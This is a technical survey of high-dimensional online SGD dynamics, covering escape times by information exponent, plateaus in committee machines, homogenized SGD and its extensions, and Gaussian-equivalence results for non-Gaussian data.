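*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, which introduced the information exponent, defines it more generally as the order of the first non-zero derivative of the population loss at zero overlap. Spiked matrices have exponent 2, and spiked tensors of order three have exponent 3. In regression, the functions z and z³, the sigmoid and the ReLU have exponent 1. Both versions of phase retrieval, with z² or |z|, have exponent 2. The function z³ − 3z has exponent 3, so subtracting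 3z from z³ turns an easy problem into a hard one.

The student may also use a function g that differs from the teacher's f. Each a_k² is then replaced by the product of the two functions' k-th coefficients, and the 2020 paper analyzes how SGD can then fail. If the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, SGD escapes from zero but stops near m = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If the second-order coefficients have opposite signs and the first-order product is zero, m = 0 is a local minimum and SGD stays there. If a linear student is trained to fit z² − 1, the loss is constant on the unit sphere.

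Rangriz derives the diffusive limit at the critical step size for exponents of 2 and above, without fixing the length of w. For the loss ½(y − f(w·x))², the equations near zero overlap have the form

dm̃ = (κ − γ)m̃ dt + noise

dr²/dt = −2γr² + cN

The signal strength κ is E[f″(z)] · E[f″(rz)], where z is a standard Gaussian. The quantity γ depends on r and is the rate at which gradient flow would shrink w in any direction unrelated to v. The term cN, with N > 0, is the heating from gradient noise.

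These two equations explain the result for exponents of 3 and above. When the length has settled, heating and shrinkage balance, so γ = cN/(2r²), which is positive. The noise maintains the length of w by adding components in random directions, while the component along v shrinks at rate γ. At exponent 3 or more, E[f″(z)] is zero, so κ is zero and nothing opposes the shrinkage, and the process is always pulled back toward zero.

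At exponent 2, κ can be nonzero, and the drift can have either sign. If κ is positive, reducing the step size favours escape, because γ at the settled length usually tends to zero as c does.

### Phase retrieval in numbers

For f(z) = z², κ = 4 and γ = 6r² − 2. The overlap therefore grows at rate 6(1 − r²), and whether SGD escapes depends on whether the settled length is below one. Without label noise, that length solves

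3r² − 1 = c(15r⁴ − 6r² + 3)

For small c this equation has two solutions. The smaller one is stable, and the larger one is a barrier above which the length grows without limit. They merge at c ≈ 0.180, and for larger c no settled length exists. Rangriz gives the critical value as 0.0901 because the loss in that paper omits the factor ½, making the gradient twice as large. All values of c in that paper must therefore be doubled to compare them with those below.

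In practice the limit on c is slightly stricter, at 1/6. Above this value, a start with length one lies above the barrier, and the perfect solution w = v is unstable because the squared error orthogonal to v changes at rate 48c − 8 near it. For smaller c, applying the same heuristic as for the spiked matrix to the growth rate gives the following escape times.

| c | Settled r² | Growth rate of the overlap | Steps to escape |
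|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 3.9 | 6.4 d log d |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 3.7 | 2.7 d log d |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 3.3 | 1.5 d log d |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 2.8 | 1.2 d log d |

With d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, SGD needs about 138,000 steps. The best c, about 0.15, is close to the value at which training breaks down, and using 0.1 instead takes only a quarter more steps.

Label noise can reverse the sign of the drift, because it adds heating, which increases the settled length. This requires a noise variance above 4, twice the variance of the signal (v·x)², and a step size in a narrow window. For a noise variance of 10, the drift pulls the overlap back only if c is between 0.091 and 0.095. Above this window the length diverges, and below it SGD escapes, so reducing the learning rate slightly would fix this failure.

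### Exponent three and above: smaller steps, many more of them

For exponents of 3 and above, no choice of the constant c reverses the pull, so the step size has to shrink faster than 1/d. A comparison of two rates shows how much faster. Per unit of t, the signal makes the overlap grow at a relative rate of about m^(k−2), which is d^(−(k−2)/2) at a random start. The noise heats w and thereby shrinks the overlap at a relative rate of about δd. The signal wins if

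δ < d^(−k/2), up to constants

The same condition keeps random fluctuations smaller than the initial overlap of 1/√d. Over n steps they add up to about δ√n, so we need nδ² < 1/d. The signal takes d^((k−2)/2) units of t to double the overlap, or n = d^((k−2)/2)/δ steps, and substituting this n gives δ < d^(−k/2).

At the largest allowed step size, the first doubling takes d^((k−2)/2) · d^(k/2) = d^(k−1) steps. For k = 3, each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, and for larger k the times shrink even faster, so the total is also of order d^(k−1). For k = 2, every doubling takes equally long and there are order log d of them, so the total is of order d log d.

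| Exponent | Step size | Steps to escape | Steps for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/d | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 1/d | d log d | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | d^(−3/2) | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | d^(−2) | d³ | 10¹² |

The last two columns omit constants and some logarithmic factors that the proofs need. The 2020 paper proves these results for a version of SGD that rescales w to length one after every step, assuming a positive initial overlap and a population loss that decreases from m = 0 to m = 1. For k ≥ 3, SGD with a suitable step size finds v if the number of steps is of larger order than d^(k−1)(log d)². With fewer than order d^(k−1) steps it fails, at least for step sizes small enough to keep the accumulated noise under control. For k = 2 the corresponding orders are d(log d)² and d log d. These differ only by a factor of log d, so the order of the escape time for k = 2 is nearly proved, but the constants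 in the tables are not.

With a step size of order 1/d, the paper's argument rules out an escape within about d^(k/2) steps, which is a million steps when k = 3 and d = 10,000. It does not show what happens after that. All these results assume a fresh example at each step, and reusing data can reduce the number of examples needed.

Once the overlap is of order one, the exponent hardly matters. The paper's simulations use d = 3,000. Starting from overlap 0.5, students with f(z) = z² and f(z) = z³ − 3z both recover v well within 1.5 million steps and stay close to the predicted curve. From random starts, the runs for z³ − 3z extend to 90 million steps, nearly all of them spent reaching a visible overlap. The time this takes varies a lot between runs.

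The 2020 paper puts the final descent at order d steps. For k ≥ 3, this holds only if one raises the step size back to order 1/d after the escape. With a step size of d^(−k/2), d steps can move the overlap by only about d^(1−k/2), so the descent takes order d^(k/2) steps, which is still a vanishing fraction of d^(k−1). Since the step size needs to be small only near zero overlap, a schedule that starts low and rises makes sense for these problems.

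### When several parts have to be learned together

With several hidden directions, the order in which SGD finds them affects the learning time. Take the target z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the projections of x on two orthogonal directions. SGD learns the first direction quickly from the linear term, after which the product z₁z₂ is effectively linear in z₂. SGD therefore finds the second direction faster than the product's degree of two would suggest. As Zhou and colleagues recount, the learning time in such "staircase" problems depends on the largest jump in degree from one stage to the next, and correlations between the projections can lower the effective exponent.

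Depth can also make an easy function harder to learn. Dai and Bruna (2026) study a two-layer target in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*. Each input is a d × d array of independent Gaussians. The first layer takes the inner product of each patch (a set of d numbers) with the same hidden vector and applies a function φ of exponent 1. The second layer combines the resulting d numbers using another hidden vector and a similar function. The student has the same structure, and SGD trains both layers at once, keeping each weight vector at length one.

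Let m₁ and m₂ be the overlaps of the two layers with their hidden vectors. Apart from error terms, they grow at least as fast as the solution of

dm₁/dt = b₁m₂(1 − m₁²)

dm₂/dt = b₂m₁(1 − m₂²)

where b₁ and b₂ are positive constants. Each layer receives a signal only in proportion to what the other has learned. With either layer fixed at the right answer, the other would have exponent 1 and no escape problem. Trained together from random weights, they start near a saddle, which is a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others. If b₁ = b₂ = b, the sum m₁ + m₂ grows at rate b while the difference shrinks at the same rate, so a positive sum makes both overlaps positive at about the same time.

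Dai and Bruna prove that both overlaps reach order one after order d(log d)² examples with a step size of order 1/(d log d). They then raise the step size to order 1/d, and both overlaps come within ε of 1 after order d log(1/ε) more examples. The main difficulty is that the second layer's inputs are not Gaussian. To treat them as nearly Gaussian, the proof requires hidden vectors in which no single coordinate dominates.

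The product structure suggests that with K layers, each overlap would grow in proportion to the product of the other K − 1, like a single overlap with exponent K. The formula d^(K−1) then agrees with the result for K layers that the same paper reports from companion work, although that work uses a different loss and a favourable start. If φ itself has a higher exponent, the signal at the start is smaller than the error terms in the proof, and SGD does not learn in the simulations.

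### Plateaus in committee machines

SGD is slow near zero overlap and also on the symmetric plateau that Saad and Solla found in committee machines, which are two-layer networks with fixed output weights. Swapping two student units does not change the network's output, so if two units have identical overlaps, the ODE keeps those overlaps identical. The plateau can end only if the units' overlaps differ.

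A small difference that starts at size ε grows like εe^(μt), so it takes about log(1/ε)/μ units of time to become visible. From random weights in dimension d, the differences start at order 1/√d, so the plateau lasts about (log d)/(2μ) units of time. At the critical step size, this is again order d log d steps, even though the network has already learned something before the plateau begins.

Studies of networks with different sizes and activations support this account. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) considers students with more units than the teacher. The height of the plateau does not depend on the number K of student units, but its length is proportional to K. In an example with four student units and two teacher units, two student units end up imitating each teacher unit. The paper describes the plateau's length as "inversely proportional to the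 logarithm" of the initial variance of the overlaps. But exponential growth implies that the length increases linearly with the logarithm of one over that variance, so a smaller initial difference means a longer plateau.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) isolates the effect of dimension by studying gradient flow, which has no noise. From small random weights of standard deviation σ, the two units first approach a symmetric saddle. With constant probability over the initial weights, the escape time is a multiple of log(1/σ), plus ½ log d, plus a bounded term. In experiments with σ = 10^(−4), the escape time grows roughly linearly in log d, while the time from escape to full convergence hardly changes. The dependence on log d therefore does not require gradient noise, since the very small initial asymmetry of a random vector in high dimension is enough to produce it.

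Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, find that ordinary gradient descent also takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are more correlated. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each update according to how strongly it changes the network's output, has no plateau in the limit of a small learning rate. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* reports much shorter plateaus with an update rule optimized for fast learning. Plateaus are thus a property of plain gradient steps, and other algorithms can avoid them in the teacher-student problem.

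For networks whose width p grows in proportion to d, Zhou and colleagues estimate a much later separation of the units. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target collectively, with every individual overlap still of order 1/√d. Single units begin to match single teacher units only after about

p^r/(log p)^(r−2) steps

where r is the lowest degree above two in the Hermite expansion of the activation function. For r = 3 and p = 1,000 this is about 1.4 × 10⁸ steps, up to a constant. Having learned the linear and quadratic parts helps, because they no longer contribute to the gradient noise. This shortens the wait by a constant factor but doesn't change the power of p.

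### Unstable fixed points that hold on to SGD

Escape requires noise, or an initial difference, in a direction that grows. Some unstable fixed points provide neither. The 2022 paper mentions geometric Brownian motion as a simple warning:

du = bu dt + su dB

When b > 0, the fixed point u = 0 is unstable without noise, and the average of u grows at rate b. But log u has drift b − s²/2. If s² > 2b, almost every path converges to zero, and a few very large values account for the growing average.

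In the two-cluster classifier, the quarter-circles where both units serve the same cluster are unstable only at their end points. With vanishing cluster noise, random fluctuations do not slowly carry SGD along the arc to an end, from which it could reach a good classifier. In the diffusive limit around a point inside the arc, the noise acts only across the arc.

The exact SGD update shows why. Let a_i be the output weight of unit i and m_i its overlap with the cluster centre. Without noise within the clusters, an example from the cluster that both units respond to multiplies a₁ + m₁ and a₂ + m₂ by the same number, and an example from the other cluster shrinks both by the same penalty factor. The ratio of the two sums therefore stays constant for any step size and any length of training. On the quarter-circle a_i = m_i, so this ratio determines the position on the arc. Only noise within the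 clusters can change it, but the paper's diffusive limit assumes that this noise vanishes and so gives no estimate of how long the change would take.

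## Correlated inputs and models that need many statistics

For linear regression with input covariance C, the chain of equations for R_k = (w − v)ᵀCᵏ(w − v) does not close in general. But each R_k is a weighted sum of the same d numbers, the squared components of w − v along the eigenvectors of C. Tracking these numbers individually gives a closed system, but the number of equations grows with d.

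### One block for each eigenvalue

Collins-Woodfin and colleagues do this for a general loss. Their inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of C stay bounded as d grows. Let e₁, …, e_d be the corresponding eigenvectors, each of length one. With one weight vector and one hidden direction, the loss is ψ(w·x, v·x, ε), where ε is label noise, and each eigenvalue gets a block of three numbers:

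q_i = d (w·e_i)², m_i = d (w·e_i)(v·e_i), h_i = d (v·e_i)²

The factor d makes them of order one, and h_i never changes. Since w·x and v·x are jointly Gaussian, the population loss Φ depends on the changing entries only through two weighted averages:

Q = (1/d) Σ λ_i q_i = wᵀCw and M = (1/d) Σ λ_i m_i = wᵀCv

Write A₁ = 2 ∂Φ/∂Q and A₂ = ∂Φ/∂M. By the chain rule, ∇Φ = A₁Cw + A₂Cv, so the component of the gradient along e_i is λ_i times a combination of w·e_i and v·e_i. Expanding one SGD step at δ = c/d as before gives

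dm_i/dt = −λ_i (A₁m_i + A₂h_i)

dq_i/dt = −2λ_i (A₁q_i + A₂m_i) + cλ_i G

Here G = E[(ψ′)²], where ψ′ is the derivative of ψ with respect to w·x. The last term, the heating term, is larger in directions where the inputs vary more, because each step moves w along the input x.

The equations for each block involve only that block's entries and the three numbers A₁, A₂ and G, so the blocks do not interact directly. These three numbers are functions of Q and M and are the same for every block. If C is the identity, averaging over the blocks recovers the two equations for the overlap and the squared length. With several weight vectors and hidden directions, the entries of each block become small matrices.

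The A₂ term in the paper's second equation is half its correct size because the paper omits one of two transposed terms. In linear regression without label noise, the printed equation would move w away from v, even though the gradient is zero there.

Theorem 1.1 compares the covariance matrix of w·x and v·x under SGD with the solution of these equations. For any fixed T, the largest difference over the first T·d steps (up to t = cT) is at most d^(−ε) for some ε > 0. This bound fails with probability smaller than any fixed power of 1/d. The comparison stops early if the weights exceed a chosen length or reach a point where Φ is not smooth. If the loss grows at most quadratically, the length cannot become infinite in finite time. This condition covers linear and logistic regression, but not phase retrieval, whose loss is quartic. A second theorem extends the comparison to other statistics,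 including ‖w − v‖², and allows any ε below ½. For some losses, the comparison can be extended to order d log d steps.

The system has two unknowns for each eigenvalue, so a model with d weights has 2d equations. We can reduce this number because blocks with nearly equal eigenvalues obey nearly the same equations. For example, we can sort the eigenvalues into 50 bins, average the blocks in each bin, and solve 100 equations whether d is a thousand or a million. This suggests calling a description low-dimensional if, over a fixed time and for a given accuracy, the number of unknowns stays bounded as d grows. The description for correlated Gaussian inputs meets this condition.

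The proof replaces the list of statistics with functions of a complex number z, such as (w − v)ᵀ(z − C)⁻¹(w − v). For large z this function equals R₀/z + R₁/z² + R₂/z³ + …, so it contains every Rₖ in the chain.

### Homogenized SGD

The blocks describe statistics of the weights but do not produce a path for the weights themselves. For that, Collins-Woodfin and colleagues introduce homogenized SGD, a stochastic differential equation in the full weight space. In rescaled time it reads

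dW = −∇Φ(W) dt + √(cG/d) C^(1/2) dB

where B is a d-dimensional Brownian motion. The noise has variance of order 1/d in each direction but, as in SGD itself, it adds up over the d directions. For a function of W, Itô's formula adds to the ordinary chain rule half the second derivative times the variance of the noise. For ‖W‖², direction i contributes cGλ_i/d, and the d directions together contribute

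cG · (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d

This is the heating term, averaged over the blocks. It is proportional to c², the square of the learning rate, when time is measured in the paper's units, steps divided by d. The random part of the change in ‖W‖² has variance 4cGQ/d per unit of t, which does vanish as d grows.

Homogenized SGD has two practical advantages over the block equations. Itô's formula gives the rate of change of any smooth statistic without expanding the SGD update again. Because W is a point in weight space, we can also study its overlap with a direction that was not on the original list, such as the minimizer of a penalized loss.

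The theorem guarantees only that the statistics of W and of the SGD weights agree to leading order. The weights themselves need not be close, just as two runs of SGD on different examples end at different weights. In linear regression with C equal to the identity and no label noise, adding up the SGD steps gives R = ‖w − v‖² a variance of 2(2 − c)²R²c/d per unit of t, whereas homogenized SGD gives it 4R²c/d. At c = 1, the variance under homogenized SGD is therefore twice the correct value. For escape from a fixed point, where fluctuations matter, it is safer to compute the noise from SGD itself.

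Earlier stochastic differential equation models of SGD usually matched the covariance of the gradient noise exactly. Their justification requires a small step size in a fixed dimension. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) point out in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* that in high dimension the existing proof covers only a vanishing fraction of one pass through the data. Homogenized SGD has a simpler noise term, and its accuracy improves as d grows with c fixed.

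### Linear regression as a single integral equation

For linear regression, the blocks combine into r_i = q_i − 2m_i + h_i, which is d times the squared component of w − v along e_i. With label noise of variance σ²,

dr_i/dt = −2λ_i r_i + cλ_i (R₁ + σ²)

where R₁ = (1/d) Σ λ_i r_i. Solving for each r_i in terms of the past values of R₁ and taking the weighted average gives an equation for R₁ alone:

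R₁(t) = F(t) + c ∫₀ᵗ k(t − s)(R₁(s) + σ²) ds, with k(t) = (1/d) Σ λ_i² e^(−2λ_i t)

The function F(t) is the value R₁ would have under gradient flow. The integral adds the noise that entered at each earlier time s, reduced by the decay since then. The unknown depends on an integral over its own past, which makes this a Volterra equation. One can solve it forwards on a grid of times, with a single unknown at each time.

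In the 2022 paper, Paquette and colleagues derived such an equation for linear regression with a ridge penalty, when SGD draws repeatedly from a fixed data set.

The Volterra equation also shows when training is stable. Let τ₁ = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d be the average eigenvalue. If all eigenvalues are positive, the integral of c·k over all times is cτ₁/2, so an error present now contributes a total of cτ₁/2 times its size to later errors. The error dies out if this factor is below 1, meaning c < 2/τ₁, and grows if it is above 1. When c < 2/τ₁, R₁ settles at cτ₁σ²/(2 − cτ₁).

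### The average eigenvalue limits the step size

The largest eigenvalue does not appear in this limit, although standard guarantees for SGD usually contain it. Suppose that 1% of the eigenvalues equal 50 and the rest equal 50/99, so that the average is 1. Training is stable up to c = 2. The same bound with the largest eigenvalue in place of the average would allow only c = 0.04, where SGD needs about 17 times as many examples as at c = 1 to achieve the same reduction in error.

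The same holds for other losses. The lecture slides of Paquette, in *Hitting the High-D(imensional) Notes*, give the equation for the distance to the hidden vector:

d‖w − v‖²/dt = −2 E[ψ′ · (w·x − v·x)] + cτ₁G

(The 2023 paper prints half of the right-hand side, which does not affect its sign.) The distance decreases exactly when

c < 2 E[ψ′ · (w·x − v·x)] / (τ₁G)

The two expectations depend on C only through the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of w·x and v·x. To get a bound that holds for all weights, Collins-Woodfin and colleagues assume that v minimizes the loss on every example, which rules out label noise. If ψ is also convex in w·x with second derivative at most ℓ, they prove that c ≤ 1/(ℓτ₁) is sufficient. For linear regression, where ℓ = 1, this bound is half the exact limit. The factor of two comes from their proof, and using a sharper standard inequality for convex functions (co-coercivity)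 removes it.

Their experiment uses logistic regression with d = 1,000. The labels are the teacher's probabilities, without noise. They choose several covariance matrices with average eigenvalue 1 and largest eigenvalues from 2.23 to 8.47. For each matrix they plot ‖w − v‖² after 30d = 30,000 steps against the learning rate. All the curves return to the starting distance at the same learning rate, c ≈ 12. If the largest eigenvalue determined the maximum learning rate, these learning rates would differ by a factor of almost four.

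Training makes no net progress at the crossing at 12, but v becomes unstable at a smaller c. Near v, with C equal to the identity, the formula gives a stability limit of 2E[S′(z)]/E[S′(z)²] ≈ 9.2, where S is the logistic function and z is a standard Gaussian. For c between 9.2 and 12, the equations settle at a positive distance from v that is smaller than the starting distance. The proved bound, which is c ≤ 4 because ℓ = ¼ here, is safe but rather cautious.

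The shape of the spectrum still affects the speed of convergence. For strongly convex ψ and a well-chosen c, the number of examples proved sufficient to reduce the distance by a constant factor is of order dτ₁/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. In the experiment, the best learning rate and the speed of convergence also vary with the covariance matrix. SGD learns slowly in directions where the inputs vary little, and no constant learning rate fixes this.

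### Adversarial training: the blocks are still enough

In adversarial training, the model learns from inputs that an adversary has shifted by a distance of at most ρ in the most harmful direction. For linear regression, the worst shift changes the prediction by ρ‖w‖, so the loss becomes

½(|w·x − y| + ρ‖w‖)²

The loss now depends on ‖w‖², the unweighted average of the q_i. The blocks determine ‖w‖², but the weighted averages Q and M do not.

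Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, works this out for inputs from two Gaussian clusters. Each block also contains the components of the cluster centres along e_i. The two covariance matrices may differ but must share the same eigenvectors, since otherwise they would have no common set of blocks. Sabelli proves that the equations and a version of homogenized SGD both track SGD over T·d steps, with an error of order d^(−ε) for any ε below ½. The guarantee ends if the norm of the weights grows too large or the weights reach a point where the loss is not differentiable, such as w = 0.

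For linear regression with a single cluster centred at zero, a short calculation shows what the adversary does to training. Let s be the root-mean-square residual and κ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The population gradient is

∇Φ = (1 + κρ‖w‖/s) C(w − v) + (ρ² + κρs/‖w‖) w

The first bracket effectively changes the learning rate, and the second acts as a ridge penalty. Both vary during training and depend only on ρ and the ratio ‖w‖/s. This agrees with Sabelli's result that the risk behaves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary regression with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty. If training converges, it ends at the solution of a ridge regression.

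Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate makes the distance to the best robust weights decrease throughout training, even without label noise. The term ρ‖w‖ keeps the gradient noise positive even where the model fits every unperturbed example, whereas in ordinary regression the noise vanishes at w = v. The heating term therefore eventually pushes the weights away from the optimum.

This extension passes the test for low dimension as easily as the original. If both clusters have the same eigenvectors, one can group blocks with similar pairs of eigenvalues.

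### Diagonal linear networks: a whole distribution

A diagonal linear network predicts with a linear function whose i-th coefficient is a product a_ib_i of two trainable weights. Researchers use it as a simple model of how SGD can favour sparse solutions. Write β_i for the target coefficients and scale the prediction as Σ a_ib_ix_i/√d, so that each weight is of order one. Suppose that C is diagonal. Gradient flow then changes the product at the rate

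d(a_ib_i)/dt = −λ_i (a_i² + b_i²)(a_ib_i − β_i)

The right-hand side has a higher degree in the weights than the left. The equation for the average of a_ib_i over the coordinates therefore involves averages of products of four weights, the equations for those involve products of six, and so on without end. Splitting the coordinates by eigenvalue does not help, because this happens even when all the eigenvalues are equal.

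The joint distribution of (a_i, b_i, β_i, λ_i) over the coordinates does obey a closed partial differential equation. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) encodes this distribution in a 3 × 3 matrix that depends on four complex variables. The paper proves that the loss, the average curvature and many other statistics stay within order d^(−ε) of their predicted values over T·d steps, for any ε below ½.

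The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with diagonal covariance and weights that stay bounded. The paper verifies boundedness in only one case, with identity covariance, all β_i = 1, a particular starting point and a small learning rate. It does not prove that the partial differential equation has a solution for all times. For covariance matrices that are not diagonal, it gives a candidate stochastic equation that agrees with simulations, but no closed deterministic equation, because the covariance matrix C no longer commutes with the diagonal matrices formed from the weights.

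In experiments, homogenized SGD predicts the loss better than the small-step diffusion model, and the difference grows with the learning rate. At large learning rates, the loss can rise sharply at first while the average curvature falls.

This description can be called low-dimensional because the number of unknowns does not depend on d, but that number can still be large. A grid with 50 values for each of the two trainable weights has 2,500 points for every pair (β, λ). In most cases, the authors recommend simulating the stochastic equation because it takes less computation than solving the partial differential equation.

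### Attention: an infinite system that one can cut off

Attention is the part of a language model that determines how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) influences the others. It scores two tokens x_i and x_j by x_iᵀSx_j/√d, where S is a d × d matrix. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) studies losses that depend on a fixed number of these scores when the rank of S grows with d. A teacher with its own matrix S* supplies the targets. In the tied version, the student sets S = WWᵀ and trains W.

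As d grows, the centred scores become jointly Gaussian. The population loss then depends only on a few numbers such as tr(S²)/d and tr(SS*)/d, where tr denotes the trace. But the gradient changes S by products of S with itself and with S*. The equation for tr(SS*)/d therefore contains tr(S²S*)/d and tr(SS*²)/d, and their equations contain traces of products of four matrices. Splitting the statistics into blocks for each eigenvalue cannot close the system, since S and S* generally have different eigenvectors and those of S move during training.

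Xu and colleagues prove that SGD follows the infinite system of equations for these traces, and that setting all traces of more than D matrices to zero causes an error that shrinks exponentially in D. Exact equations can require an infinite system, since they show that for one quadratic example no finite system of ODEs reproduces all possible trajectories. But for any desired accuracy, a fixed number of traces is enough, so this description also passes the test.

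The theorem assumes Gaussian tokens, a smooth loss, a step size below a small constant times 1/(d log d), and enough weight decay to keep the matrices bounded. In simulations with d = 400, the matrices stay bounded even without weight decay. With steps this small, the gradient noise adds no heating term, so the limit is a gradient flow. The form a corrector would take here is unknown.

The equations show an unexpected effect of writing S as WWᵀ. With the multiples of the identity removed from S and S*, a random start has zero overlap with the teacher in the limit. In a single-index model this could be a fixed point. Here the trace of WWᵀ is positive, which, under a mild condition on the loss, gives the overlap a non-zero rate of change from the start. The student picks up the signal after order d² log d examples. The logarithm comes from the largest step size the theorem allows, not from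 a slow escape. If SGD trains S directly, the overlap can stay at zero on this scale.

With separate factors, S = UVᵀ, the result depends on a fast first phase in which the average score settles while the overlaps hardly change. The student then learns the signal on the same scale only if this phase has broken the symmetry that keeps the overlap at zero.

### Width proportional to dimension: closed at first, then open

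For committee machines whose width p grows in proportion to d, Zhou and colleagues replace the p² overlaps between student and teacher units by their moments. The first moment is the sum of the overlaps divided by p, the second is the sum of their squares divided by p, and so on. They do the same for the overlaps among the student's own units.

The equations for the first moments involve only the first moments. These moments describe the linear part of the target, which the student learns in order d/η steps, where η is the learning rate in the paper's units and tends to zero. The second moments describe the quadratic part and take order d²/η steps. Their equations contain products of several overlaps, which Zhou and colleagues evaluate by assuming that the overlaps are jointly Gaussian. Under this assumption, four changing numbers describe the early training of a network with p·d weights.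 At width 400 and d = 100, the predicted loss agrees closely with simulations for several activation functions, up to the plateau where individual student units have not yet matched individual teacher units. For a quadratic activation, the agreement continues until the loss reaches zero.

These results have not been proved. Besides the Gaussian assumption, the derivation assumes that the moments are nearly the same in every run, which mathematicians have proved only for narrow networks. The Gaussian assumption fails when individual units start to align with individual teacher units, because a few overlaps become much larger than the rest and the first two moments no longer determine the higher ones.

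Zhou and colleagues can estimate when this happens, but they have no closed system for what follows. At a fixed learning rate, the measured times follow the estimate without gradient noise, which is of order

p^(1+r/2)/(log p)^((r−2)/2) steps

where r is again the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion. The largest networks have p = d = 560. For r = 3 the main power is 2.5, compared with 3 in the estimate that lowers the learning rate to control the noise. At these sizes, SGD evidently does not need the lower rate.

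In the tied attention model, the loss depends on W only through WWᵀ, so rotating the columns of W among themselves does not change the loss, and traces contain all the relevant information. In the committee machine, this is true only of the quadratic part. Learning this part determines the teacher's weight vectors only up to a rotation that mixes the units. Terms of degree three and higher depend on the individual units, and there are p units to match. A description whose size stays bounded as d grows is known for the first stages of training, but nobody has found one for the later stages, when the student has to match individual units.

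## Data that are not Gaussian

The closed systems so far rely on w·x and v·x being jointly Gaussian. With other inputs, the dynamics can depend on the individual entries of w as well as on the inner products.

Phase retrieval shows how. Let the coordinates of x be independent with mean zero, variance one and fourth moment μ₄, which is 3 for a Gaussian variable and 1 for a coordinate that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. If no entry of v is large, the population drift of q = ‖w‖² becomes

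4q + 8m² − 12q² − 4(μ₄ − 3)S, where S = Σ w_i⁴

The overlap m and the squared length q do not determine S, so the equations for m and q no longer form a closed system. But if w has length one and its entries are all of order 1/√d, S is of order 1/d. For a Gaussian random start with d = 10,000, S is about 0.0003, and the equation for Gaussian data is nearly exact.

Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the same holds for projective models in general. Around each cluster centre, the coordinates must be independent with the same means and variances as in the Gaussian model. The ballistic limit is then the ODE for Gaussian inputs, including the corrector, provided that every entry of the starting weights and of the fixed vectors is at most

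d^(−1/2 + ζ) in absolute value, for some ζ below 1/8

They call such vectors coordinate-delocalized. A typical entry of a unit vector has size about 1/√d, and the condition allows entries up to almost d^(1/8) times that size. At d = 10,000 the limit is 0.032, but the largest entry of a Gaussian random start is usually about 0.04. Such a start is more likely than not to satisfy the condition only when d exceeds about 200,000. The condition is therefore a poor test for a particular network, though it is useful for proofs.

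The loss must be smooth, as in the Gaussian theorem, and the inputs need finite moments up to an order that increases with the degree of the polynomial bounding the loss's derivatives. Logistic regression needs 24 moments and phase retrieval needs 84, though these numbers were not optimized. Bounded inputs, such as pixel values, have finite moments of every order. The input coordinates can have different distributions.

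### Why the weights have to stay spread out

The product w·x is a sum of d independent terms w_i x_i, so one expects a central limit theorem. The proof replaces the coordinates of x by Gaussian variables one at a time and tracks the average of a smooth function of w·x. In a Taylor expansion in the i-th term, the first- and second-order parts have the same average before and after the replacement, because the first two moments match. The third-order part changes the average by at most a constant times |w_i|³. All d replacements together change it by at most a constant times

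Σ |w_i|³

This sum is about 1.6/√d for a Gaussian random start of length one, which is 0.016 at d = 10,000. For a unit vector along a coordinate axis it is 1, so the bound is useless there.

The corrector also involves ‖x‖². Non-Gaussian inputs lack the independence that simplified this term in the Gaussian case, but ‖x‖²/d differs from 1 by only about 1/√d, so the corrector has the same limit.

The proof is hard because the weights depend on all previous examples, so SGD could concentrate them on a few coordinates, and the central limit theorem would fail. Gheissari and Jagannath therefore follow each entry of w separately. Under Gaussian inputs, the average gradient is a combination of the weight vectors and the fixed vectors, so over a fixed time it can enlarge the entries by at most a constant factor. Non-Gaussian inputs add an error of order d^(−1+4ζ) to each entry of the gradient. The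 squares of these errors sum to order d^(−1+8ζ), which stays bounded only for ζ up to 1/8.

Gradient noise moves each entry by order 1/√d in total. This is harmless for any single entry, but the proof requires a bound on all d entries at once. By a tenth-moment bound, the noise in one entry exceeds d^(−1/2+ζ) with probability about d^(−10ζ). The probability that this happens in any of the d entries is then at most d^(1−10ζ), which goes to zero as d grows if ζ is above 1/10. The proof also requires ζ below 1/8, so any value between 1/10 and 1/8 works.

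Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023) had encountered the same difficulty in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*. For inputs with independent coordinates, they bound the difference between the true gradient along v and its Gaussian counterpart by a constant times √(Σ w_i⁴) + √(Σ v_i⁴). The bound is of order 1/√d for spread-out vectors and of order one for sparse vectors. They conjectured that SGD avoids sparse points for long enough to escape from a random start. Gheissari and Jagannath's result is a weaker version of this conjecture, with a looser bound on the entries and a shorter time span.

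### The deep Gaussian equivalence conjecture

Physicists were already using Gaussian equations for inputs that are far from Gaussian. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) take inputs from a generator, a network that turns a Gaussian latent vector into, for example, an image. A teacher network with random weights computes the label from the latent vector, and a two-layer student network receives only the generated input. They conjecture that if the inputs are only weakly correlated, the numbers w_i·x entering the student's hidden units and the corresponding numbers in the teacher become jointly Gaussian in high dimension, even after training. One form of the conjecture covers online SGD over a number of steps proportional to d, and the other covers weights that minimize the loss on a fixed data set.

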